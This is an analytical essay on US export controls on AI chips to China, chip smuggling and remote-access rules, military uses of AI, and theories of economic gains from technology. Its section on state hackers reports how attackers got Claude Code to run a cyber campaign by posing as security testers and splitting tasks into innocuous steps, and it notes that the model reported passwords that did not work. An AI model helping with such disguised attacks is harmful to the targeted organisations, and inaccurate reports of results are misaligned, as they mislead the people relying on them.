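The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. A chip needed a licence for China only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and legally kept selling them in China as the A800 and H800.

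A year later BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, which is how much arithmetic a chip can do for its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it also extended licensing to 43 countries to control chips routed to China through third parties. From November 2023, companies with headquarters in China needed a licence wherever they operated. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied to their foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's rated arithmetic speed but faster memory.

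The December 2024 package extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, favoured 18 close partners and set quotas for many other countries. It would also have controlled the weights of advanced AI models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In May 2025 BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, and took another eighteen months to issue a replacement.

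In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, but in July it agreed to let them resume. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's rated computing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that the order won't take factory capacity from them and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security. An independent tester in the United States must also check the chips' performance.

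Nvidia's trade with China did not recover after the United States allowed sales to resume. In an August 2026 filing, Nvidia still described itself as effectively excluded from China's data-centre market, according to NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*. Chinese regulators were partly responsible. They had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia's low sales are therefore a poor measure of the effect of the American controls.

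| From | Best Nvidia AI chips that a Chinese company could buy at home under US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 and later H800, with slower connections |
| November 2023 | H20, with much less arithmetic |
| April 2025 | Not even the H20, in practice |
| July 2025 | H20, with a licence |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence |

The strictest version of the policy lasted about three months. Throughout the period, Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad.

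### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule against such renting in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which is dated Sunday 15 November 2026. BIS filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, then published it and brought it into force on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Reports disagree on whether the rule was issued on the 16th or the 17th, but the 17th, the date given in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), matches none of these steps.

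The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

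"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's rated computing power, at one data centre or across linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model, which ten thousand chips could train in 17 days, would take seven or eight months on 760. A Chinese laboratory could do useful research below the limit but would struggle to keep up with the frontier.

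BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social-media user sees. Some of China's largest AI developers also run such systems, including ByteDance, which built TikTok. Applying the exemption will therefore require distinguishing one use of a rented chip from another inside the same company.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as requiring licences, with an exception for preapproved parties.

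John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but a Chinese company can still apply to buy H200s for use in China. BIS will judge applications under the new rule case by case, as it does for H200s, so how restrictive the rule is depends on how many licences BIS grants.

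The new rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already barred exports of chips to third countries for renting to Chinese companies. But it had earlier advised that the export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and notes that BIS had lobbied for a new law to let it regulate such services. The agencies were also split. BIS's announcement describes the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was doing too little about diversion.

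### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a serious breach of the controls.

Court cases provide firmer numbers but cover only what investigators found. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with an American server maker over an alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion in servers. Even if the whole sum had gone on chips, it would have bought about 62,500 at roughly $40,000 each. The value of what reached China may be lower, since the $2.5 billion covers all the servers in the alleged scheme.

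Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings and power systems, and it covers both planned and finished installations. One project in Inner Mongolia, described in Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*, would spend 1.5 billion yuan on a site with 625 H200 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 300,000 yuan of spending per chip. The figure for a project in Gansu is about 378,000 yuan.

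If the other projects cost about as much per chip, the whole list would total between 61,000 and 77,000 chips, about a quarter as many as the largest American data centre had at the end of 2025. This estimate assumes every project gets its chips, but the Gansu documents don't show whether the chips arrived. Some projects also use H800s, which Chinese companies could have imported legally before the 2023 revision. Mint reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on an American blacklist, bought just two H200s in October.

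Whether smuggling undermines the controls depends on who gets the chips. Tens of thousands of smuggled chips would matter a lot to a single laboratory that could use them all for one training run, but would do little for a country that wants AI in every factory. Most public estimates of smuggling don't break the total down by user.

Chinese companies also gained access to advanced AI chips by renting computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. As the controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in the region. Until the new rule, this appeared to be legal under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) enforcement of the law,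 although BIS had warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military or intelligence use.

South-East Asia's chip imports overstate how much computing power Chinese companies rented there, because some of the chips served other customers and smugglers may have sent others on to China. No public data show how much of the region's capacity Chinese companies used.

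### What scarcity did to Chinese developers

Chinese AI executives have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more computing power to research on the next generation of models.

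An executive can stress a chip shortage to excuse a weak model or support a request for state help, but doing so also warns investors and customers that the company may fall behind. The complaint is also consistent with DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips. Chinese companies' interest in renting chips abroad is further evidence of a shortage, since they would have had less reason to do so if suitable chips had been plentiful at home.

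The controls made compute scarcer for Chinese developers, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also concluded. According to Stan, the Commission's report found that China's military was still trying to obtain Nvidia's best chips. This suggests that Chinese chips are not as good, and it bears more directly on the aim of the 2022 controls than any chatbot's test score. It is harder to say how much the scarcity has weakened Chinese models.

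### Three readings of the same gap

The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to eight months in general ability. The success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was evidence that the first limits on chip exports were too loose, because DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, which the 2022 rule had let Nvidia sell. DeepSeek still had those chips after the rules were tightened in 2023, so R1 could not show what the tighter rules would do. R1 therefore does not settle whether the controls have failed, as many people conclude from the small gap that remains after four years.

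Defenders of the controls argue that without them the gap would have vanished. A rough calculation shows what would have to be true. Suppose that compute is the only thing that separates the two countries' models, and that the compute used to train the best ones grows fourfold each year. A country with less of it then lags by

months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(4)

If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, the ratio that Anthropic cites for a tightened policy, it would lead by about 21 months. With five times as much, it would lead by 14 months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 2.2.

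The actual lag of seven months is thus much shorter than national compute totals would suggest. Chinese developers may have pooled their chips, rented more abroad or made better use of what they had. They also learned from published research and from distillation. The lag is consistent both with the view that the controls failed because these substitutes worked, and with the view that the controls succeeded because China would have caught up or gone ahead if it had also had as many chips as America.

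Comparing the gap between Chinese and American models before and after the controls would be the usual way to measure their effect, but there is hardly any earlier period to compare. Epoch AI's record of frontier models from both countries begins in 2023, after the controls did, and ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rule. The effects are also delayed, because Chinese chip designers stockpiled foreign memory. They stockpiled so much that the ban of December 2024 is only now becoming a severe limit, and a measurement taken in 2025 would not have shown this effect.

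It is also unclear how much compute Chinese companies would have bought without export controls. If Anthropic is right that they are short of money as well as chips, part of the compute gap would exist anyway, which weakens Anthropic's own case for the controls.

The third reading is that the controls hastened China's self-sufficiency. Its opponents reply that Beijing's chip programmes predate the controls, and the dates support them. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its industrial policy in 2015. Its 2017 AI plan also treated high-end chips as a weakness.

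But a government's desire for domestic chips doesn't make companies want to buy them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, put his company's share of the Chinese market at 95% before the controls. Chinese customers had little reason to put up with Huawei's immature software while they could buy Nvidia's chips. The controls gave them a reason, and every laboratory that now debugs its code on Huawei chips makes those chips more usable for others. Washington probably sped up the growth in demand for Chinese chips, while its limits on memory and lithography slowed the supply. Supply is still the tighter constraint, with Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. If Chinese factories solve their manufacturing problems, they will already have buyers for their chips.

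### Who wants what, and why

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, has argued since the early rules that the controls do the United States more harm than good. He says that American companies lose sales that pay for research, while Chinese toolmakers gain customers who used to ignore them. Beijing also retaliates, and the two governments find it harder to cooperate on AI safety. He doubts that the delay the controls achieve justifies these harms. Triolo works for a firm that advises multinational companies, including ones that do business in China, and those clients would benefit from looser rules.

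The strength of Triolo's argument depends on how much the delay is worth. If AI spreads gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, a few months are worth little, while the lost customers may never come back. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a few months could be worth more than the whole semiconductor trade. Triolo's list of costs doesn't settle which view is right. But most of those costs are commercial, so people who favour controls for ordinary commercial competition need to justify them.

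Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have trouble winning them over. Nvidia also wants the revenue, but the mechanism is real, because software habits are hard to change. The argument would be stronger if Huawei had unsold chips. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. A million H200s would provide about as much computing power as a million H100s, which is more than the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production in 2026.

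Keeping China dependent on Nvidia chips also requires Beijing's cooperation. Chinese officials are discouraging purchases of the chips, evidently to avoid that dependence. Nvidia has meanwhile lost its most prominent advocate, Huang, who resigned in November 2026. NDTV reports that his departure could weaken the company's lobbying as members of Congress press for tighter controls.

Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, wants the loopholes closed. Its position is at least consistent with the chronology, since in four years the United States never combined strict limits on selling chips with strict limits on renting them. But no result could disprove the claim that the policy would work if it were tightened. Each extension has needed another to protect it, from chips to memory and from sales in China to data centres in Malaysia. The latest also burdens companies in friendly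 countries, and Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel that BIS hasn't already approved.

### Retaliation

China also controls inputs that the United States needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates production of gallium, which is used in some specialised chips.

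Beijing has used this position repeatedly. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after BIS announced its package of controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment. China's April 2025 controls on several rare earths responded to American tariffs rather than to chip controls.

On 29 September 2025, BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. On 9 October, China announced rare-earth controls that covered even foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. After trade talks, both governments suspended their new measures. The American suspension was to last until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

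China had therefore got the United States to shelve an export control within seven weeks. The bargain covered more than those two measures, so nobody can say exactly what each one secured. But it showed that China can influence how much harm the United States suffers for tightening controls, and that Washington may end up trading a control away. Building mines and refineries elsewhere would reduce China's leverage, but that takes years.

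The remote-access rule has drawn a milder response so far. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to the state-run Global Times (2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and talked of maintaining good relations. Beijing may have decided not to risk a crisis over the rule, or it may be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants.

### What would tell the readings apart

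The February 2027 deadline creates a better test of export controls than anything in the past four years, because some Chinese laboratories relied on chips rented abroad more than others. If BIS refuses most licences and the heavy renters then fall behind their Chinese rivals, access to American chips mattered. If all of them keep pace, either compute matters less than advocates of controls believe or the laboratories have found it elsewhere. Comparing Chinese companies with one another also avoids much of the problem of distillation, because American companies are trying to block it for all of them at about the same time.

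Trade figures for South-East Asia should also help. A steep fall in chip imports to Malaysia would suggest that much of the earlier demand was Chinese, although part of the fall could come from the new licences delaying shipments to other customers.

Huawei's output after its foreign memory runs out will be the main indicator of China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made memory to support only about 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028. If Huawei produces several times that without smuggled parts, the controls on chipmaking equipment are failing at one of their stated aims. If its output stays near the forecast, China's factories are still held back, however much Chinese companies want to buy from them.

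If Washington approves large H200 sales and Beijing permits them, the sales will test the claim by Nvidia's Huang that trade preserves dependence. The claim would gain support if Chinese laboratories moved their engineers back to Nvidia's software and Huawei's chips went unsold. If the laboratories buy every H200 they can get and keep adapting their models to Huawei's chips, the sales will have given China more compute without slowing its chip industry.

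## Military use: procurement records, operations and exercises

The United States introduced the 2022 chip controls to hold back China's armed forces, on the assumption that better AI makes a military stronger, which is the military half of premise 1. China's leaders seem to agree. They want the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to reach what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to run weapons, command and logistics. The PLA advertises many of the things it wants to buy, so outsiders can see some of what this means in practice.

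### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A tender describes what a buyer wants and invites companies to bid. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. In others, it sought software to pick out objects in sonar data, work out what a satellite can do, or forecast unrest from news and social media. Many of the tenders were for technology to find American ships and submarines, which would be China's main obstacle in a war over Taiwan.

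Much of the list has little to do with frontier AI. It includes face-recognition cameras for military bases, number-plate readers and data storage, and the definition of "AI-related" covers hardware that may only support an AI system. Probasco and her co-authors found no tender for a major weapon. Most tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

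Tenders for commercial language models multiplied in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents were far fewer than one in 10,000 notices. Reuters saw a dozen tenders for DeepSeek and one for Alibaba's Qwen that year.

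*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes individual procurement requests. A unit in Anhui province wanted a practice network for hackers, linked to DeepSeek and capable of "intelligent attack". Another unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted one to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or produce propaganda.

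The PLA works with general-purpose models, but few of them are at the frontier. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory planned to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thinks the PLA has probably noticed the limits of general models in intelligence work and prefers specialised versions. It also thinks the PLA has very likely built tools on models from Meta and OpenAI. If the PLA can adapt older models from either country, it has less need for the newest ones.

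Hacking may be an exception. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP has an annex on the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai. The Cyberspace Force is one of three forces that China created in 2024 and placed directly under its top military body. According to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), the three forces' work includes hacking, electronic warfare and psychological warfare. The committees also report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers Zhipu's newest model the best open-weight model yet for hacking. Anyone can download the model's weights, so the Cyberspace Force doesn't need a contract with Zhipu to use it.

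### American chips in military laboratories

A congressional commission found in November 2026 that PLA-linked units had repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025. The units wanted the chips for cyber security, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*. The Pentagon's December 2025 report also described the PLA as reliant on American AI chips. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained that the Pentagon did not address Trump's decision to sell China better chips.

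The purchases on record are small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Buyers often hid the chips in large orders for many different products. The laboratory that planned to use DeepSeek-70B asked for 16 H100s, which fit in two servers and are about 2% of the amount at which the new rule on remote access takes effect. Rules written for data centres are poorly suited to stopping purchases this small.

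Public records miss secret purchases, so these figures are minimums. The records also contain little information about when the chips were acquired. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't determine whether the Nvidia chips had arrived before the ban. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old chips enable nothing new, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but its claim about quantity may well be right, since Huawei makes hundreds of thousands of chips. PLA units still request Nvidia chips, perhaps because their software already runs on them.

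McFaul and Bresnick have a better argument for the controls. They argue that because civilian companies build China's best models and the PLA adopts them, anything that slows DeepSeek also slows the PLA. This is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how much the PLA gains from a model that is six months newer.

### Why a tender doesn't prove a capability

A tender proves only that someone in the PLA wanted to buy a system. A company then has to win the contract, build the system and get it through testing, and a unit has to learn to use it and trust it in combat. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether any of the tenders had produced a working system that the PLA adopted.

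Contract awards are one step closer to military use. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. State-owned firms and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA won the most. Private firms have won most of the DeepSeek-related work, according to Cheung and Lau, and one of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust. The PLA later suspended 100 Trust from procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

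Claims about products and test results need the same caution. The state arms maker Norinco has shown a military vehicle, the P60, which it says can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour with DeepSeek's help. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claim that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the reported speed does not show whether the assessments were any good.

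The records could also understate the PLA's capabilities. The PLA doesn't advertise its most secret programmes, so its best systems may be missing from all of these studies.

### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Like Chinese tenders, these contracts don't show what troops can do with the results. Under the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026, the newest models are supposed to reach American forces within 30 days of public release.

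That target matters more than it may seem. The model a soldier uses is behind the frontier by

months its developers trail + months the army takes to field it

A lead in developing AI is worth little to a military that is too slow to field new models. The fielding times in this example are invented. If Chinese developers trail by seven months and the PLA takes six more to field a model, its soldiers are 13 months behind the leading American models. If the Pentagon takes 18 months, American soldiers have an older model than the PLA's, even though American companies lead. If it takes one month, American soldiers are a year ahead.

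The Pentagon set out to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 and reportedly got hundreds. Probasco and her co-authors argue in *Foreign Affairs* that China is betting on incremental gains, while American procurement has long moved "at a glacial pace" (quoted in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*). The American military may also be unable to use an American lead in AI. In early 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow them to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

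### AI in recent wars

The best-documented battlefield effects come from narrow AI. Ukrainian drones use small image-recognition models to stay on target when the enemy jams the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but it implies that one drone with this guidance can hit as many targets as about five without it. The model runs on a cheap chip aboard the drone, and a lead in chatbots would not improve it.

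A 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 reported that Israel's Lavender system scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage flagged as many as 37,000 of them. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. Lavender as described was a narrow system that only scored people. The main lesson from its use is that officers may spend very little time checking a list produced by a machine.

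The American Maven system began in 2017 as software for spotting objects in drone footage. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war. This is the best evidence that AI saves an army labour, and it predates the wide use of language models. The corps needed years of repeated exercises to reach that level of efficiency.

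The US military has since used frontier models in combat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Claude built in, helped choose and rank targets in the war with Iran. In both cases the United States was much stronger than its opponent, so neither shows how much a better model would help against an equal.

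### State hackers

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

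Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models and from alarm about China, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check. If its account is accurate, this is the clearest public case of a Chinese state operation using a frontier model, and America's lead in AI did not prevent the operation from using an American one. But because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, the company could see the activity and ban the accounts.

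Chinese hackers had already done more serious damage without such help. One group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years when American agencies described its work in 2024. Lin (2026) told the congressional review commission that American intelligence expects China to be able to disrupt such infrastructure, and that intervening in a war over Taiwan would probably have "significant but recoverable" effects. Frontier AI would let such a force work faster and attack more targets at once.

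### What war games can and can't show

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about an AI race in which teams play governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects over several rounds, and facilitators decide what happens. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described the lessons of 43 games. Races tended to make the world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last, and theft of AI technology could change the outcome. These lessons are the facilitators' impressions. Because the facilitators also decided how powerful AI would be, the results show how informed people behave if AI is decisive but can't establish that it is.

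In another exercise, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and had language models play the same roles. People and models broadly agreed on strategy but differed considerably in the specific actions they chose. Behaviour also varied between models and with the researchers' instructions. These results are a reason for caution about using models as advisers, but the exercise did not test either side's lead in AI.

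CSIS ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a report published in 2023. The invasion usually failed, with heavy losses on all sides, and the United States typically used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. The game was not about AI, but it shows a limit on what AI could add, since software that finds twice as many ships is of little use once the missiles have run out.

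### From better models to stronger armies

Anthropic's case that new AI models can quickly add to a country's power is strongest in hacking, which requires no factory or shipyard. Anthropic argues that a government can field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else knew of them. The Firefox browser provides some evidence of how fast this can happen, because its makers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview's help than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same bugs.

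The advantage would be temporary. UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, and once the other side has a comparable model, it can find and fix the same flaws. But intruders inside a network can leave themselves other ways back in, so a lead of a few months could give a government access that lasts for years, provided it used the lead promptly. This is the strongest argument for premise 1, and it doesn't require superintelligence, though such access would fall far short of the disarming strike that Aschenbrenner imagines.

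In most other kinds of fighting, software speeds up only part of an operation. If AI cuts 48 hours of planning to 48 seconds, as the Xi'an researchers claim, and the fleet then needs ten days to load and sail, the operation takes ten days instead of 12, a saving of about 17%. Better planning might still win a battle, but speed alone adds little when moving ships and ammunition takes most of the time. Speed matters more against an incoming missile. If a crew has ten minutes to respond and spends eight of them working out what is coming, fast software saves most of those eight minutes.

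Chinese military writers have doubts about the PLA's AI tools. Cheung and Lau cite PLA writers who say that DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small drones and that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes produces unstable or overaggressive targeting plans. Others complain that test samples are small and that performance varies when the network is under strain. A senior colonel at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

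China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and the PLA's own newspapers have complained for a decade that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of officers is one reason the PLA wants AI to support decisions. Good advice might help a mediocre commander do better, but an officer who can't judge a situation is also poorly equipped to notice when the software is wrong.

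The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the one Aschenbrenner needs. AI already makes armies more effective, mostly through narrow systems and years of practice, and the newest models could give a state with capable hackers a real advantage for some months. No public record shows that a lead in frontier models has decided a conflict between comparable powers, but no such conflict has taken place since these models appeared, so the records don't rule out that a lead could decide one.

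### Why faster machines make Taiwan more dangerous

China claims Taiwan, and the United States might fight to defend it. Chinese forces regularly rehearse a blockade of the island, and the early hours of a rehearsal could look much like those of an attack. Both sides have good reason to use AI to tell the difference, but using it may make the problem worse.

Warning systems give false alarms, and when real attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose preparations for an attack are under way on one day in 1,000. A system detects them 99% of the time and raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. The chance that any given alarm is real is

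0.99 × 0.001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 5%

A government will probably recognize a false alarm if it has a day to investigate, but it may act without waiting if it expects missiles within minutes. This is especially likely if the other side's software has detected the first government's forces going on alert and raised a second alarm.

Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave a government entering a crisis without knowing that its systems were compromised. An enemy might also trick an AI system into misinterpreting its inputs. A new hacking tool loses value once the rival catches up, which makes these risks worse by giving its owner a reason to strike first.

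The PLA wants systems that use news and other public data to predict political events. If an American president sent an aircraft carrier as a warning, these systems might classify the move as preparation for an attack. Probasco and colleagues think Washington may have to rethink how it signals its intentions.

AI could also make crises safer. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it might give leaders better information and be less prone than people to fear and wishful thinking. Human staff have also misread radar screens. Whether AI makes crises safer or more dangerous overall will depend on how much time the systems leave for checking. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control in November 2026, but a person who must approve a machine's recommendation within two minutes has mostly nominal control.

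Probasco and colleagues want the two governments to discuss how they use AI in military decisions, though they doubt that a binding agreement is likely. Even without one, each government could require a second, independent system to confirm any alarm. In the example above, if the second system had the same error rates, its confirmation would raise the chance that the alarm was real from 5% to about 71%. The second check would occasionally miss a real attack, and it would use up some of the time that both armies are buying AI to save.

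## Economic advantage: adoption data and earlier technologies

Besides its military claim, Premise 1 holds that a lead in AI will make a country much richer than its rivals. Scholars have long disagreed about whether the country that invents and sells a new technology gains more from it than the country that uses it most widely. The revenue of AI companies is the relevant evidence if inventors gain more, while the use of models in hospitals, banks and factories, wherever the models came from, matters more if users do.

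### Who gained from computers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how fast ordinary firms adopt a general-purpose technology matters more than a few years' monopoly on the invention, because the gains are spread across the economy and take decades to arrive. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in many industries and yield their gains only after those industries reorganise their work. Ding thinks the speed of adoption depends heavily on training, and that a country needs many competent engineers who can fit the technology to a particular business more than it needs a few brilliant scientists.

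The older view, which George Modelski and William Thompson defended in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), is that countries rise by dominating leading sectors, the newest and fastest-growing industries. These countries' firms earn monopoly profits until rivals catch up, and the profits help pay for further innovation and armed forces.

In the 1980s this view implied that Japan would become the leading economic power, as many Americans expected. Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, led the world in consumer electronics and by the end of the decade sold about half of all semiconductors. But in the 1990s Japan fell further behind the United States. Ding argues that this happened because the computer was the technology that mattered, and American firms adopted it faster, in shops and banks as well as in electronics factories. American universities had set up computer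 science departments early and trained many more software engineers than Japanese universities did.

Computers took a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade. An extra 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years makes output per hour about 15% higher, a large gain but far less than the tens of percent a year that Aschenbrenner thinks AI could bring.

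Electricity took even longer. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and passed half only around 1919. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners replaced the one large engine that turned shafts throughout the building with a small motor on each machine, and redesigned their factories around these motors.

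### How far the cases stretch

Ding has three main cases: Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's in the second, and Japan's failure to overtake America in the third. The United States won two of the three, but it also had a huge home market and attracted skilled immigrants, so its success is hard to attribute to the spread of technology alone. Japan's property and stock-market crash and ageing workforce may also help explain its failure. Some of America's acceleration after 1995 came from the companies that made computers and chips, which is consistent with the leading-sector view.

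AI may also differ from computers and electricity. A company can start using a model over the internet in an afternoon, though reorganising its work around the model takes longer. AI may also come to do most AI research, as premise 2 assumes, whereas people did most of the work of developing the technologies Ding studied. If that happens, the country with the best models could pull ahead in the technology while everyone else was still learning to use the previous version.

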